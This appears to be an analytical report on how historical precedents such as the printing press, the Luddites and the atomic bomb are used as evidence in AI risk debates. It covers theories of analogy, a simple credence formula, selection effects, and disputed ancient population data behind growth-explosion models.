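# How Much Weight Contested Historical Technology Analogies Deserve in AI Risk Arguments

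## How past technologies are used as evidence about AI

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite an earlier technology, or an attempt to control one, as evidence of what AI will do or how governments could manage it. A past case used this way is a precedent. The most common precedents are the printing press, steam power, electricity and the atomic bomb, and even writers who agree about little else cite them.

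The most familiar use of past technologies is to reassure. People feared them, they turned out well, and so the fear of AI is probably misplaced too. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes this argument in the headline, which says history "Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". In *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been*, a columnist for the London business paper City AM recalls telling a sceptical professor that mass adoption of technology "always has turned out well for humanity". Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* quotes a sixteenth-century vicar's warning to his flock that "printing will root us out", and puts Elon Musk's talk of AI as "summoning the demon" in the same tradition. Brookings draws a milder conclusion, though. It grants that most inventions had both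 good and bad results, and asks regulators to focus on a technology's effects rather than on broad fears of the technology itself.

Other writers use history to doubt that AI will change society much, or quickly. They argue that many technologies arrive with large promises, but few transform society, and those few do so slowly. Bhide (2024) uses this argument against people who rank AI with nuclear annihilation. He points out that aeroplanes, motor vehicles, personal computers and mobile phones have all been used in war. "Yet life goes on", he writes, because the technologies developed step by step, and courts, legislatures and police adapted along with them.

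People who raise alarm about AI usually compare it to nuclear weapons. In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that AI's own developers had declared it a threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, treat his words as typical of how leaders received the warnings. The same comparison can also reassure. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, accepts that the danger is existential but offers nuclear policy as proof that governments know how to handle such dangers. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, suspects that most of these comparisons offer comfort. He observes that people who invoke fascism or the arms race pick stories with endings they can live with, since fascism lost and the superpowers managed the arms race. Gibbons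 (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also objects to nuclear analogies, arguing that they are steering AI policy off course.

Some of these writers argue by analogy and others from base rates. An analogy is an inference about a new case from one or a few past cases that share features with it, as when someone reasons from the nuclear bomb to AI because both could kill on a vast scale. A base rate requires a reference class, which is a set of past cases chosen by a stated rule. The base rate is the share of those cases in which some outcome occurred, and a forecaster who starts from it rather than from the details of the case at hand takes the outside view. The City AM columnist in effect asserts a base rate of 100 percent for mass-adopted technologies. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) contains a more careful version of this reasoning. Because a long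 run of predictions that some new tool would ruin people's minds have failed, one should give the next such prediction a lower probability before looking at its particulars, although AI may differ in kind from the earlier tools.

Forecasters disagree about which class of past cases AI belongs in, and much depends on the rule for membership. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington security institute CSIS, places AI among predictions of imminent catastrophe, along with the population bomb and peak oil, and reports that none of them came true. No such list could include human extinction, because nobody would survive to compile it. At least one entry also looks doubtful. CSIS counts a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million. That figure is close to the count of confirmed deaths, but the World Health Organization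 estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, think that much of the dispute over AI's future is about the past. They ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, will transform society at all, and leave aside whether AI will do good or harm. They argue that experts who disagree about whether AGI will be transformative differ less over AI itself than over how technology changes in the long run.

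One classification divides the experts into transformationalists and skeptics. Strong transformationalists think continued AI development will inevitably alter society profoundly, while weak ones think this is only likely. Skeptics doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Weak skeptics are willing to forecast decades ahead but dispute the rate of growth or the model. Strong skeptics think that nobody can usefully forecast that far, or that nobody should prioritize such forecasts.

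Anyone in either camp must answer, or assume answers to, three questions: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and we could recognise one, over what span of time it makes sense to predict technology, and whether technological growth will be exponential, steady or stagnant. Fisher and Severini frame the last question in terms of how fast bottlenecks appear and how fast innovations clear them. If bottlenecks appear faster, growth stalls; if the rates match, growth stays steady; if innovations come faster, each one makes the next easier and growth becomes exponential.

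The inventor Ray Kurzweil is their main example of a transformationalist. He concedes that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. But he argues that each new technology takes over from the old one and climbs more steeply, so the whole series grows exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, traces it back to the Big Bang, and projects it forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams had similarly derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled, and by 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025.

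Theodore Modis, a skeptic whose data Kurzweil used, replies that anything growing under competition meets a limit, so Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Such a mistake would be easy to make, because an S-curve starts out almost exponential. The standard S-curve is N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula is approximately K·e^(r(t − t₀)), which is exponential growth. When a technology has reached 5 percent of its ceiling, the two curves still differ by only about 5 percent. Researchers can therefore estimate the growth rate from early data, but they can learn almost nothing about the ceiling, which is what Modis and Kurzweil disagree about.

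Modis himself underestimated a ceiling in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to level off at around 72 percent. Use in the United States had reached about 92 percent when Fisher and Severini wrote, and was still rising. Modis had called his forecast notional, and a share of the population at least has a natural maximum. The history of technology as a whole has no obvious maximum, so anyone who fits either curve to it is assuming whether one exists.

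This argument is strong where the claims span centuries, but weaker where a test could settle the matter. For example, Fisher and Severini list among the skeptics' reasons the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that systems that learn from human behaviour will not outperform humans. Measurements can test that claim, whatever one thinks of Adams's argument about coal. Machines could also transform a society while philosophers were still disputing whether to call them intelligent. But Fisher and Severini are right that the historical assumptions themselves have consequences. States and companies that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, which helps bring it about.

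### Four links from a precedent to AI

A precedent counts as evidence about AI only if it meets four conditions. The episode must have happened as told, and the technology, protest or treaty in question must have caused the outcome. The same mechanism must also operate for AI, and the case must not have been chosen because of how it ended. If any condition fails, the precedent no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

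*History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, uses two past cases to argue that the people who now object to AI will probably protest loudly and fail. In the early 1470s, Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano, petitioned the Doge against the printers, who were flooding the market with cheap copies of Ovid. The Doge ignored him. In the 1810s, the Luddites, textile workers in the English midlands and north, broke the machines that threatened their trades, and they also lost.

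The article's history is fairly accurate. It even corrects the popular picture of Luddites as unthinking enemies of progress, following recent historians who describe them as a skilled elite who had served seven-year apprenticeships in trades once protected by law. There were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, in an industry with as many as a million workers. However, the article's list of past alarms over new media includes both Plato's complaint that writing teaches badly and Socrates' fear that it would "create forgetfulness". This Socrates is a character in Plato's own dialogue, the *Phaedrus*, so the article counts one complaint twice.

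The cause of the Luddites' defeat is harder to establish. Transformer attributes it to numbers, since far more people stood to gain from cheap cloth than to lose by it, and the winners ignored the losers. Yet the same article reports that the government sent around 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital offence. It does not address the counterfactual question of whether the Luddites would have lost without the troops. If the soldiers decided the outcome, the lesson for AI concerns what a state will do to protect machinery, and the relative number of winners and losers is irrelevant.

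The reassuring argument also has a problem. Industrial machinery eventually made people richer, but for about three decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not. Economic historians call this period Engels' Pause. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, quoted in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), say the gains spread partly because workers "organized, challenged elite-dominated choices about technology and work conditions". If they are right, resistance helped spread the gains, so it makes little sense to cite those gains as proof that resistance was needless.

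Technological determinism, the view that a technology's properties largely fix its social effects, makes this easy to miss. Fisher and Severini find a version of it in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which technology seems to have a fate of its own. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) instead separate structural consequences, which follow necessarily from a mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. A printing press necessarily produces thousands of identical copies, but on their account, splitting the Catholic Church also took translators into the vernacular and princes willing to protect them. They acknowledge that people can dispute where the line falls, and they question where it falls for AI, asking whether today's systems are opaque because of how they work or because people have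 failed to invest in understanding them.

The main complaint is that writers who call AI a new printing press rarely explain whether they mean the scale of copying, the blow to established authorities or the speed of cultural change, each of which points to a different policy. The backlash comparison relies on a fairly clear property, which is that the losers were few and politically weak. But the article itself observes that the lawyers, doctors and writers whom AI threatens make up a much larger share of the population than past losers did, and that they have an outsized influence on politics and the media. AI therefore differs from the earlier cases in the property on which the comparison depends. The article keeps its conclusion anyway, arguing that most people will welcome lower legal fees.

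A reader who replied to the article gives a different reason to doubt that the history applies to AI. The reader argues that earlier machines extended human thought or multiplied human labour, while AI replaces the thinking itself, and that the sectors that once absorbed displaced workers can now be automated too. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* makes the same distinction, calling AI agents the first tools to offer a substitute for "the inferential step itself". This is a serious objection to any promise that displaced workers will find new and better jobs. It is a weaker objection to the claim that protest will fail, since a machine that replaces thinking could still spread despite protests from the workers it replaces.

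The article draws many of its cases from major breakthroughs in communications technology, all of which met dire warnings and all of which spread. This creates a selection effect, because a technology that its opponents had stopped would never have become a major breakthrough. A fairer test would start with a list of technologies that met organised opposition, whatever became of them. That list would include Germany's nuclear power stations, the last of which closed in 2023 after decades of protest. The article also makes a narrower claim, that hardly any group of workers has managed to block a technology entirely in the long run. Under that wording, a twenty-year delay counts as a defeat, though a worker twenty years from retirement would not see it as one.

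### Why historians' disputes matter

Most people who write about AI take their historical precedents from well-known books rather than archival research, and the popular version of a story can persist for decades after research has revised it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, interviewed in The Progress Network's *Why AI and Drones Won’t Bring the Apocalypse*, recalls that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, used to give new employees Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* because he saw parallels with AI.

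AI writers still use a story from Rhodes's 1986 book. In it, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements on graphite, a material that can slow neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. German physicists had tested impure graphite and got a misleading result, which they could not check against Fermi's. They turned to scarce heavy water instead, and their programme never recovered. In 1989 the historian Mark Walker, working from German records, gave a different account. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle had recognised that impurities spoiled the test and had told the army's weapons office how to make graphite pure enough, but the office chose heavy water, mainly for economic reasons. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the older story in his essay series *Situational Awareness* to argue that AI laboratories should guard their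 secrets. That conclusion may be right, but on Walker's account the graphite episode is poor evidence for it, because the Germans already had the information that Fermi withheld.

Matias (2026) describes another such revision, *Strange Stability*, a new book by the Harvard historian of science Benjamin Wilson about the scientists who warned of nuclear catastrophe in the 1960s. According to Wilson, experts at universities and think tanks gained money and power by advising the government and advocating arms control. Anyone who cites those scientists as a model for today's AI researchers now has to account for this less flattering history.

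Historians also contest the claims that the stirrup gave rise to feudalism and that print by itself transformed European thought, and political scientists disagree about how much a treaty explains why so few states built the bomb. These disputes concern different steps in the arguments. Walker's evidence refuted a causal claim, but most of the events did happen, including Fermi's silence and the German choice of heavy water. Knowing only that historians dispute a story is therefore not enough to tell whether the argument about AI is weaker, because the argument may not depend on the disputed part.

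## How much a disputed precedent can shift a forecast

Philosophers have studied arguments from analogy since Aristotle without finding a general rule that separates good ones from bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, there is not even a plausible candidate. Weighing the number of similarities against the number of differences doesn't work, because many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. The accounts of Mary Hesse, Paul Bartha and John Norton are still useful for judging historical precedents. They differ considerably, but all three require more than resemblance.

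### What makes an analogy evidence

Hesse, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, set out analogies in two columns in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. One column lists features of the familiar case and the other lists the matching features of the new one. Horizontal relations run across the columns and are similarities or differences. Vertical relations run down a column and are usually causal. Leopold Aschenbrenner's use of the graphite story, to argue that AI laboratories should guard their secrets, looks like this in her scheme:

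| | Graphite, around 1940 | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Rival states wanted the same weapon | Rival states want the same technology |
| Similarity | A few physicists held a key result | A few companies hold key methods |
| Action | Fermi withheld his measurements | Companies guard their methods |
| Outcome | Germany chose heavy water and fell behind | Rivals fall behind (inferred) |

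The similarities in the first two rows are real, but the argument depends on the vertical relation in the left column, between Fermi's silence and Germany's choice. Hesse required such relations to be causal "in some acceptable scientific sense", and Mark Walker's work in the German records is evidence against a causal link here. More similarities between 1940 and today would not make that link more likely.

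A closer analogy can support a weaker argument, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more closely today. But cold hinders life, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

The encyclopedia describes Hesse's causal condition as too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, although he knew of nothing that causally connected this property to the other twelve. The guess was reasonable because the correlation was strong, and Franklin could test it. A single historical episode provides neither a correlation nor an experiment, so if its causal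 explanation fails, it gives little reason to change a forecast.

Paul Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, restates his 2010 model, which has two requirements. The first, prior association, is a clear connection in the past case between the outcome and the features shared with the new case. The second, potential for generalisation, is that nothing known prevents the same connection from holding in the new case.

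One of his examples comes from geometry. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The prior association is the proof about rectangles. If two adjacent sides add up to a constant k and one of them is x, the area is x(k − x), which is largest when x = k/2. To judge the analogy, a mathematician asks whether each step of that proof has a counterpart in three dimensions, not how much boxes look like rectangles.

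A historical precedent comes with a causal account, not a proof. That account determines which features were critical to the outcome, so historians who disagree about the cause also disagree about which similarities count. If Fermi's silence misled the Germans, the critical feature is that they could not get the result any other way, and the question for AI is whether rivals could rediscover a company's methods. If the German army's weapons office chose heavy water for economic reasons, the critical features are budgets and materials. The question for AI is then what rivals can afford or obtain, and secrecy matters little.

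Bartha's test is lenient. An argument passes if at least one critical feature is known to have a counterpart in the new case and no critical feature is known to lack one. Unchecked features do not count against it. Passing shows only that the conclusion is a "serious possibility" worth investigating.

John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, rejects formal tests for analogies. He argues that each sound inference rests on a particular fact that covers both cases, which he calls the fact of analogy. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and compared them to mountain peaks on earth that catch the sun while the plains below are still dark. His inference that the moon has mountains was sound because straight rays of sunlight cast shadows the same way in both places. The earth was only a convenient illustration, and Galileo could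 equally have described a face turning towards a lantern.

Norton thinks we find out how strong an analogy is by investigating the fact it rests on. Physicists in the 1930s modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, and a later textbook by John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences. Blatt and Weisskopf compared the model's predictions with measurements instead of weighing one list against the other. They found that the model described the excited states of nuclei badly but did rather well on the limit at which nuclei split.

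In the graphite argument, the fact of analogy would be roughly that a capable rival who cannot read a result will take years to find it independently. Researchers could test that claim on many discoveries, including recent ones in AI, by measuring how long rivals took to reproduce unpublished methods. If the claim held up, the argument for secrecy would not depend on the graphite story.

Bartha objects that Norton often gets the order of reasoning backwards. In many cases nobody knows the covering fact yet, and people use the analogy to look for it. Around 1870 some physicists guessed that the lines in hydrogen's spectrum were like the notes of a vibrating string, so their frequencies should form simple whole-number ratios. They had no independent support for the idea and it failed, but Bartha thinks it was initially worth taking seriously. He argues that, on Norton's account, they had no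 warrant for it at all.

Most historical precedents for AI are in the same position as the hydrogen guess, because nobody has established a law about how societies respond to powerful technologies. On Bartha's view, such precedents can suggest hypotheses, but on Norton's they have no force until someone supports the general claim behind them. Norton's is the better standard for a forecast, since a forecaster has to say how likely something is, not just that it deserves study. But his standard is hard to apply to forecasts about AI systems that do not exist yet. Bartha's *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* (2022) raises this difficulty for black holes and the distant past, where scientists cannot settle a disputed analogy by direct observation.

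### A formula for weighing the links

None of these accounts gives a number. The formula below is new to this report and deliberately simple, and its inputs are invented for illustration. The formula covers the first three of the four links between a precedent and AI.

Let r be a forecaster's credence, or degree of belief, that the record is accurate. Let c be the credence that the technology or decision caused the outcome, given that the record is accurate, and t the credence that the same mechanism works for AI, given the other two. Multiplying them gives rct, the probability that all three links hold. If p1 is the probability of the AI outcome when all three hold, and p0 its probability when at least one fails, the forecast is

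P = rct·p1 + (1 − rct)·p0

which is the same as p0 + rct(p1 − p0). The precedent can therefore move the forecast from p0 towards p1, but only by the fraction rct of the distance.

Suppose the outcome is that secrecy at AI laboratories delays a rival by at least a year. Secrecy might do that whatever happened in 1940, so let p0 be 0.3, and let p1 be 0.8. Let r be 0.95, because historians agree on the main events, and t be 0.4, because AI methods may leak or be easy to rediscover. A reader who knows only Richard Rhodes's version of the graphite story might set c at 0.8, which makes rct 0.304 and the forecast about 45 percent. A reader persuaded by Walker might set c at 0.15, which makes rct 0.057 and the forecast about 33 percent. The historical dispute therefore changes the forecast by about 12 percentage points, and the second reader's forecast is only about 3 points above the 30 percent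 that a forecaster who ignored the precedent would give.

The transfer value, t, limits how much any historical discovery can change the forecast. If new documents proved Rhodes's version, c would be 1, but t would still be 0.4, so the forecast would be only 49 percent. A forecaster would then learn more from studying how AI methods spread than from more archival research.

The formula is easy to misuse. Each credence has to assume that the earlier links hold, or the same doubt will be counted twice. Dividing the argument into more steps can also make a precedent look weak, since five steps at 0.8 each multiply to about 0.33. And the formula treats a technology as either the cause of a change or not a cause at all, when a historian may well conclude that it was one of several causes.

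A more serious fault is that it uses the same p0 however the precedent fails. Some failures count against the conclusion. If Walker is right, German physicists worked out for themselves what Fermi was hiding, so the episode is a small piece of evidence that secrecy does not work. To allow for this, let the probability of the AI outcome be 0.2 if the causal link is the one that fails, and keep it at 0.3 if the record or the transfer fails. With c at 0.15, the forecast becomes

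0.057 × 0.8 + 0.8075 × 0.2 + 0.1355 × 0.3 ≈ 0.25

where 0.8075 is the probability that the record is right and the causal story wrong, and 0.1355 covers the remaining failures. The forecast is now below 30 percent. A forecaster who accepted these numbers should be less confident in secrecy after hearing the graphite story than before.

It is also unclear what the starting figure of 30 percent should leave out, since most people who forecast AI already know the famous precedents and may have allowed for them before anyone makes the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general form of this problem for Bayesians, who treat learning as revising probabilities in light of new evidence. An analogy usually rearranges facts people already know, so strictly it gives them no new evidence. One reply is that analogies help set the initial probability rather than revise it. On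 that reading, a forecaster should use the formula once, when first arriving at a number, and not raise the number each time someone repeats the analogy.

In *Confirmation Based on Analogical Inference*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter discuss a more elaborate philosophical model, in which a structure shared by two systems connects a hypothesis about the first to a hypothesis about the second. Their example is a drug trial on rats. If the drug cures rats, it is more likely that rats' immune systems work as the researchers suppose. That makes it more likely that the relevant structure is present, which makes it more likely that the drug will cure people. The chain works only if the researchers are initially uncertain about the shared structure, the structure makes both hypotheses more probable, and the rat results support the hypothesis about rats.

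The model's conditions are too easy to meet. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter point out that the Big Bang is a common cause of everything that came after it, so if the model described the only kind of analogical support, almost any fact would very slightly support almost any hypothesis. Calling a precedent "some evidence" about AI is therefore almost uninformative unless we also say how strong that evidence is.

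In *The Formal Structure(s) of Analogical Inference*, Gebharter and Osimani found another odd result in a model of this kind. As one's belief that the two systems are similar grows, evidence from the first can give less support to the hypothesis about the second. In the rat example, this may happen because a researcher who is already nearly certain of the shared structure has almost nothing left to learn about it from the rats. Forecasters who use published models therefore still have to judge the particular case.

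### How the search for cases changes their weight

The formula has no term for selection, the fourth link. A case can have an accurate record, a sound causal story and a mechanism that applies to AI, and still mislead about p1 because a writer chose it for its dramatic ending. In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod proposed treating the known features of a case as a random sample of all its features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that anyone presenting an analogy is partisan, since advocates pick out the similarities and critics pick out the differences. People choose historical cases in the same partisan way, and simple arithmetic shows how far this can shift a forecast.

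Suppose a writer claims to have found a pattern in the history of technology, such as that societies regulate dangerous inventions only after a disaster. If the pattern were real, 30 percent of past cases would fit it; if it were not, 5 percent would fit by coincidence. Someone draws one case at random, and it fits. That result is six times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (0.30/0.05). This number is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. A reader who had put the chance of a real pattern at 30 percent should raise it to 72 percent.

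Now suppose that the writer searched 50 cases and tells the reader only that at least one of them fits. If the pattern is real, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7^50, which is almost exactly 1. If the pattern is not real, the chance is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 0.92. The likelihood ratio is about 1.08, so the reader should move from 30 percent to about 32 percent. The case may be the same one as before, but it is weaker evidence because the search would probably have found a fitting case even if the pattern were not real.

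A shorter search does less damage. With 10 cases, the ratio is about 2.4. But readers seldom know how many cases a writer considered and discarded, and the writer may not know either after years of reading history without keeping count.

The remedy is to report both how many cases fit and how many were examined. On the same assumptions, 15 fits in 50 would favour the pattern by about ten million to 1. Three fits in 50 would count against it by about 8,000 to 1, because a real pattern should have produced around 15. The break-even point is between seven and eight fits. A writer who had to look through 50 cases to find three vivid examples may therefore have good evidence against the conclusion without realising it.

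All of this assumes the cases are independent. Three independent random fits would have a combined ratio of 6 × 6 × 6, or 216. The ratios can't be multiplied this way when the precedents come from one school of history, because historians who share teachers, archives and a theory of change are likely to make the same mistakes. If a school assumes that technology drives social change, its accounts of the plough, the printing press and the steam engine will tend to agree whether or not the assumption is right. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter describe a network with the same structure, in which two things are connected only through a common cause. Anyone who already knows the state of that cause learns nothing about one of them from the other.

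Even a mild suspicion of this kind has a large effect. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a school's historians see the pattern in every case they study, and that otherwise they judge each case accurately. If they report that one random case fits, the ratio is about 2.6 instead of 6. If they report that three random cases all fit, the combined ratio is about 1.2 instead of 216, so three cases are weaker evidence than one. Even if the pattern were real, three random cases would all fit less than 3 percent of the time, so three fitting cases in a row are mostly evidence that these historians find the pattern wherever they look. A fourth case from the same school would not help much, but one from historians who reject its theory might.

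### Possible and probable

Many arguments from precedent don't need to establish a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a conclusion plausible can mean that it has some degree of probability, or only that there is enough reason to take it seriously. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* adds a middle grade, in which the analogy raises the probability of a conclusion without making it high, and gives an example of each grade. Engineers can predict the drag on a full-sized ship from tests on a small model because they know the law that connects the two. Tests on mice can raise the probability that a treatment will work in people. An archaeologist who compares an ancient object with a modern one often shows only that an explanation is worth considering.

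The archaeologist Christopher Donnan wanted to explain odd marks on the necks of clay pots that the Moche people of ancient Peru had made. Modern potters in the region put similar marks on their pots to tell them apart after sharing a kiln. These potters belong to a population that traces a continuous link to the Moche, a closer connection than any between AI and the printing press. Donnan still offered the comparison only as a possible explanation that others could test with more data.

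One sound case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. The closure of Germany's nuclear power stations may be such a case. If the historical record is accurate and protests were among the causes, then organised opposition can help to end an established technology in a large industrial country, and the claim that it never does is false. A counterexample refutes that claim whether a critic searched for it or drew it at random.

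To apply the possibility to AI, a writer must also show that no known difference between the technologies would rule it out. Governments can see a nuclear power station and switch it off, but people can copy an AI model and run it in another country. This difference may well matter for a ban on AI, but much less for a campaign against building data centres, which are as conspicuous as power stations. The same precedent can therefore establish the possibility for one kind of opposition to AI but not for another.

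None of this shows how often protest succeeds. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that protest will stop some use of AI at 1 percent because protest has never stopped an established technology. The German case removes the reason for that estimate but doesn't show whether the new one should be 3 percent or 30. Transformer's examples of defeated scribes and weavers likewise show only that protest can fail, which nobody disputes, and not that it probably will.

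## Doubtful historical numbers in AI arguments

The record, the first of the four links between a precedent and AI, can be wrong because somebody guessed a figure or misremembered a conversation. Later writers then repeat the figure or story without the original doubts. This problem affects estimates of ancient world population, which support an argument that economic growth, perhaps driven by AI, could explode within decades. It also affects two anecdotes about nuclear physicists that people tell in debates about AI risk.

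### Growth that reaches infinity

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years. An exponential has a fixed doubling time, so it cannot describe both. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses an equation in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. In its simplest form it is

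dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

where y is output or population and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, a·y^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is positive, the solution is

y(t) = (y₀^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b)

where y₀ is the starting value. The expression in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = y₀^(−b)/(a·b), and at that moment y becomes infinite. The doubling times show why. If b is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. After a doubling that took 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and infinitely many further doublings fit into the following 1,000 years.

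In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. They probably chose the day as a joke. The date has passed, and population growth had been slowing for decades. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's less technical account, the growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

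Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered an economic reason for the curve. He assumed that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. Since everyone can use an invention once it exists, doubling the population makes technology improve twice as fast. He also assumed, following Malthus, that when technology improves, population grows until income falls back to its old level. Population growth is then proportional to technological growth, which is proportional to population, and this gives the equation above with b equal to 1.

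Kremer tested the prediction on 37 estimates running from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual population growth. He also had evidence that did not depend on these estimates. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and one another. By 1500 the Old World, with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania in order of size. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculated a 1 in 24 chance that the four regions still inhabited would fall into this order by luck. The result is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

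In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted a different curve to world output, combining three exponentials that he called hunting, farming and industry. Their doubling times were about 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. The average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best curve of von Foerster's type, although Hanson's curve had more adjustable parameters. No exponential reaches infinity, but Hanson estimated that if another mode followed with a speed-up like the earlier ones, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. A later version of the paper gives the doubling time in days. The forecast rests on three past speed-ups, and one compares early human growth with the growth of animal brains. Nobody has observed the 6.3-year doubling time, since Hanson thought the industrial transition was only about half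 complete.

Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added randomness to the explosive curve, so that a plague or a lucky invention could change the later path of output. Using output since 10,000 BC, he estimated b at 0.55 and the median year of explosion at 2047, give or take 16 years. Although he doesn't believe output will become infinite, he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

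By a rough calculation, recent growth implies a later explosion than 2047. In the simple equation, the time left before the explosion is 1/(b·g), where g is the current growth rate. World output grew by about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. With b at 0.55, that leaves around 50 years, which puts the explosion in the late 2060s. An explosion in 2047 would have required growth of roughly 6.5 percent in 2019. Roodman found the same problem in his own tests. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of his simulations from earlier data, and since 1990 it has repeatedly been low compared with the simulations.

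### Where the ancient figures come from

Kremer and Roodman both took their population figures from 10,000 BC onwards largely from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and he and Jones were frank about the quality of their data, writing that "we haven’t just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman's ancient output figures mostly repeat the population figures, because he multiplied population by an income per head that started at $400 and hardly changed.

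Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones produced the figures in their population atlas. McEvedy and Jones concede that there are almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and none for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, yet they give figures for both. For 35 percent of countries, they give the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also adjusted figures to suit a theory. They defended their world total for AD 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. Anyone who uses that total to find the shape of the curve is therefore partly measuring McEvedy and Jones's expectations.

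Kremer anticipated a version of this objection. He argued that if McEvedy and Jones had filled gaps by assuming constant exponential growth, acceleration would have been harder to find. That is a fair reply for gaps between two sound figures, but their total for AD 1, 170 million, makes acceleration easier to find. On their numbers, population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600, so the growth rate roughly doubled. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben put the total for AD 1 at about 255 million. If we change only that figure, the two rates become 0.042 and 0.047 percent, and most of the acceleration disappears.

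Older figures are more doubtful. Hanson used the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC. Roodman found that multiplying Weiss's own figures for area and population density gives 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily supposed that his paper contained an error.

Roodman tested whether doubtful data affected his forecast. When he lowered all the figures, the oldest by the most, the median predicted date of the explosion moved only from 2047 to 2050. Raising them moved it to 2043. Because this test shifts every early figure in the same direction, it cannot show what happens if one total, such as that for AD 1, is wrong relative to its neighbours. The starting date matters far more. With a start in 10,000 BC, the model makes an eventual explosion practically certain. Fitted to a million years of data, it gives a 98 percent chance that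 humanity, starting from its size in one million BC, would never have taken off.

### One industrial break

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, concluded that the premodern data offer very little support for a long acceleration. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC trace back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the growth equation to population data from before 1700, the plausible range for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which means ordinary exponential growth, and ends just below Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel gave even this result little weight because the data were so bad.

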